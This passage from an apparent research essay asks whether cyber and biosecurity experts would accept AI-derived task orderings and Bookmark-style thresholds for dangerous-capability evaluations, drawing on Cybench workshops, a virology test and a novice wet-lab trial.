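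| Challenge | First solve time | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 28% | 28% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 45% | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 40% | 32% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 60% | 55% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 70% | 70% | 75% | 38% | 38% |

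If an expert accepts the order, her estimates should never fall as the challenges get harder, because a model that can solve a harder challenge can also solve the easier ones. But experts 1 and 3 gave a lower estimate for Unbreakable than for Network Tools, even though Unbreakable had taken people three times as long. They did this in their first estimates too, before their group discussed Unbreakable. Expert 1 thought Unbreakable was tedious and needed less creativity. Expert 4 at first gave Unbreakable the higher estimate but worried that its solve time was misleading, and after the discussion gave both challenges 45%.

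This looks like item disordinality, but the experts were estimating how much a model would help with malware, not how hard each challenge was. Expert 1 may have thought that Unbreakable was less useful to an attacker, not that it was easier.

Apart from that pair, every expert's estimates rose with solve time. Some of the rise may have come from the order in which the challenges were presented, since some participants said they felt inclined to raise their estimate with each new challenge. A second group that saw the challenges in random order would have shown how much of the rise came from the order.

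The experts used the order even though some doubted part of it. They would have disagreed much more about where to set a threshold. If a regulator drew the line where a model doubles the criminals' chance of success to 50%, experts 1, 3 and 4 would place it at the fourth challenge, while experts 5 and 7 would place it beyond all five. The first group reasoned that many criminals have little technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems, which an isolated challenge leaves out. This disagreement is among only five people, though, and experts 5 and 7 gave almost identical final estimates after talking to each other.

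In a later study, the same research group needed an order for BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find them. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, found that the size of the payment didn't track difficulty well. They used a procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), in which a language model ranks the tasks in four ways:

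- It scores each task's difficulty.
- It estimates how long a person would need.
- It repeatedly removes the easiest remaining task.
- It repeatedly removes the hardest.

They merged the four lists by giving each task points for its place in each one, then compared the result with a cybersecurity expert's ranking of some of the tasks. This is the closest example of an expert checking an order made by AI. But the order came from a model's estimates of difficulty, not from AI systems' successes and failures, and one expert can't show how a panel would react.

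Nine cyber experts also estimated how AI would change the risk from one kind of ransomware attack. Their estimates varied more as the benchmark task got harder. A danger threshold would probably lie among the harder tasks, where these experts agreed least.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

Biology experts have misjudged how soon AI systems would do well on a written test. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments. One question was when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language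 models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

Those forecasters would probably have thought the virology questions came too early in an AI-derived order. But this is a guess, because they gave a date for a single test and never saw a list of tasks.

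The test also measures written knowledge, which may not be enough in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

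The trial's nine total successes were too few to rule out a moderate benefit. More people with language models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis of all the tasks, their estimated chance of success on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the internet group (95% interval 0.7 to 2.6). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models dated from mid-2025, so newer ones might help more.

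This trial doesn't test whether experts would accept an order either, because it measured what people could do with AI help and had no expert review. It does suggest an objection biologists might raise. AI systems can attempt written and computer tasks much more easily than bench work, so an AI-derived order in biology would contain mostly written and computer tasks. A biologist could fully agree with that order and still say that no threshold in it shows when a novice could make a virus.

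*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports what 77 people predicted before they knew the trial's results. The table shows median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core sequence.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
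| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between groups could partly be chance. Experts seem to have underestimated AI systems on a written test in one study and overestimated novices with AI help in a laboratory in the other.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, now knowing the results. They predicted a median of 7% for the language-model group if the trial were repeated in 2026 with newer models, and the middle half of the predictions lay between 6% and 7.5%. That is very close to the observed 5.2%, given that four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 13%.

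Their views on risk changed less. When asked again about the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 people kept their forecast, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The risk forecasts moved closer together, but this may be partly because the participants had seen one another's answers. If a panel reacted to an AI-derived order in the same way, most members would believe the data fairly readily but still disagree about how dangerous the results were.

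### Checking a surprising result

Cyber experts can check a surprising position in the order much faster than biologists can. Each Cybench challenge hides a piece of text that the solver has to find, so a program can score each attempt. If a panelist doubts that a task is easy for AI systems, the evaluators can rerun it many times and show her the logs. She might see that the system solved the task as intended, found a shortcut or had seen the answer before.

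Evaluators can rerun a written biology test quickly too, but a laboratory trial takes much longer. Hong and colleagues needed 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory. To detect a rise in success from 5% to 10% with 80% power, a trial would need about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as theirs had. A biologist who thinks a laboratory task is in the wrong place in the order may have to wait years for a trial to settle the question.

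Quickly retesting a system shows whether its result was a fluke or a scoring error, but not whether the task is equally easy for other systems or matters in a real attack. Whether the task matters in a real attack was the main disagreement in the Cybench workshop. So I expect automatic scoring to help experts believe an order more than it helps them endorse a threshold.

### Reasons to expect refusal

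Experts may keep thinking about how hard the tasks are for people. In the Cybench workshop, expert 5 said of the fourth challenge, "I could not do this challenge within 4hrs", and expert 4 judged Unbreakable partly by whether a human could solve it. Such an expert could be right about how hard the tasks are for people and still dispute much of the order, as the Codeforces problems showed.

Experts may also object to the order because one hard step can block a whole attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues assume in their risk models that an attacker must succeed at every step. If an attack has ten steps, nine of which succeed 95% of the time and one only 5% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of the nine easy steps to 99%, the attack succeeds 4.6% of the time. If AI instead raises only the hard step to 50%, the attack succeeds 32% of the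 time.

An expert who knows which step usually stops human attackers will expect to find it near the back of the booklet. If AI systems find that step easy, it will be near the front, and she may think it is misplaced. Its position would be the most important fact in the booklet, because it means AI could remove the main obstacle. But if the booklet omits that step, she has good reason to reject any threshold based on it. The cyber risk models had no benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so the experts had to extrapolate from hacking tasks.

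Secrecy makes such objections harder to resolve. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, note that panelists have to see the test before they can place a bookmark. If security prevents this, they suggest holding the session after the test is over or showing the panel a different test of the same abilities, with scores statistically linked to the real one. Waiting won't help with a dangerous laboratory procedure, which is just as dangerous after the evaluation. Stand-in tasks are more promising, and the novice trial used a stand-in virus. But linking the scores requires results on both the real and stand-in tasks, and an expert could still doubt that the two are hard for the same reasons.

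The order may also change with the next model. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts agree on capability thresholds while designing an evaluation, so that they don't argue about them once results arrive. A threshold that means "everything up to page 30" is hard to fix in advance if new models change which tasks fall within those pages. Facilitators could at least show panelists which positions are unstable. Hu and colleagues' method for finding questions on which stronger models do worse also estimates where in a sequence of models success begins and how gradually it increases, and facilitators could put these estimates beside each task.

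### Importance and difficulty

Lin quotes Zieky's objection that sorting items by difficulty ignores their importance. This objection seems stronger for hazardous tasks than for school tests. On a school test, easy and hard items usually add the same number of marks to the total, whatever their importance. Among hazardous tasks, one may be essential to an attack while the next is a clever puzzle that may have no practical use.

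Take an invented list of five tasks, with item locations at a response probability of two-thirds:

| Task | Location | Role in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | Essential |
| B | 0.2 | Not needed |
| C | 0.6 | Essential |
| D | 1.1 | Essential |
| E | 1.7 | Not needed |

If the attack requires A, C and D, a system becomes dangerous when it can do the hardest of them, so the threshold is 1.1. If B alone could cause serious harm, the threshold would drop to 0.2. In both cases, experts first decide which tasks matter, and the threshold then comes from the AI results. Zieky's objection is therefore a good reason not to ask only where the tasks become too hard, but it doesn't justify discarding the order.

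The experts would also have to decide how reliably a system must complete the whole attack. Under the Rasch model, a system with an ability of 1.1 has a 67% chance of completing D, 77% for C and 91% for A. If the steps are independent, it completes all three 46% of the time. It would need an ability of about 1.8 to complete the whole attack two-thirds of the time.

Zieky and Perie describe Ebel's method, in which panelists consider both the difficulty and the importance of each question. They say it is especially useful when questions differ widely in importance, but slow and unsuitable for short tests. A panel on hazardous tasks could rate each task's importance in the same way and take its difficulty from AI results.

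Experts who agree on how important and how difficult each task is may still want different thresholds, because they weigh mistakes differently and the order of the tasks doesn't determine which weighting is right. If missing a dangerous system is as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold belongs where a system is 50% likely to be dangerous. If missing a dangerous system is nine times as bad, the threshold belongs where that likelihood is 10%.

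### Reasons to expect acceptance

Experts may use an AI-derived order because they have little to replace it with. Their forecasts missed badly in both biology studies, and some cyber experts admitted that parts of the challenges were beyond them. Expert 4 found the fourth challenge very impressive but didn't understand every stage of it, and expert 3 reported being weak at Java, the language used in the fifth. Experts who don't fully understand the tasks have little basis for saying that two of them are in the wrong order.

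Biosecurity and cyber experts may also defer to the data. Physicians and other panelists moved their judgments toward false results in the altered-data experiments, and the forecasters moved their estimates most of the way to the real results of the novice trial. Experts may defer more to AI results than to exam results, because few of them have watched many AI systems attempt the same tasks.

The Bookmark method would also save experts work. In the ransomware study, each expert could have to give 50 estimates, covering ten risk factors and five benchmark tasks, with a range and a reason for each, while a bookmark requires one decision per threshold. The researchers approached 43 experts for that study, and nine agreed to take part. If experts who distrust such exercises tend to decline, a panel will look more willing to accept an order than the profession as a whole.

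Most panels would probably use an AI-derived order and dispute a few conspicuous tasks, but they would disagree much more about the threshold. Cyber experts seem more likely than biologists to believe the order, because they can check it and because cyber tasks are closer to the real activity.

### Why deference would not validate a threshold

As on exam panels, experts' acceptance of the order would be weak evidence that it is right if they accepted it out of deference. Suppose an order has an even chance of being sound, and a panel would accept a sound order 90% of the time and a seriously flawed one 80% of the time. The panel's acceptance would raise the chance that the order is sound only from 50% to 53%. If the panel would accept such a flawed order just 30% of the time, its acceptance would raise the chance to 75%.

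A panel that trusts a flawed order can also set the threshold dangerously high. Suppose a hazardous task belongs at 0.5 logits, but several AI systems refused to attempt it and the analyst counted the refusals as failures, which moved it to 2.0. If the panel regards this task as the danger point, it will set the threshold at 2.0. Under the Rasch model, a system just below that threshold would succeed at the task about 90% of the time if it didn't refuse.
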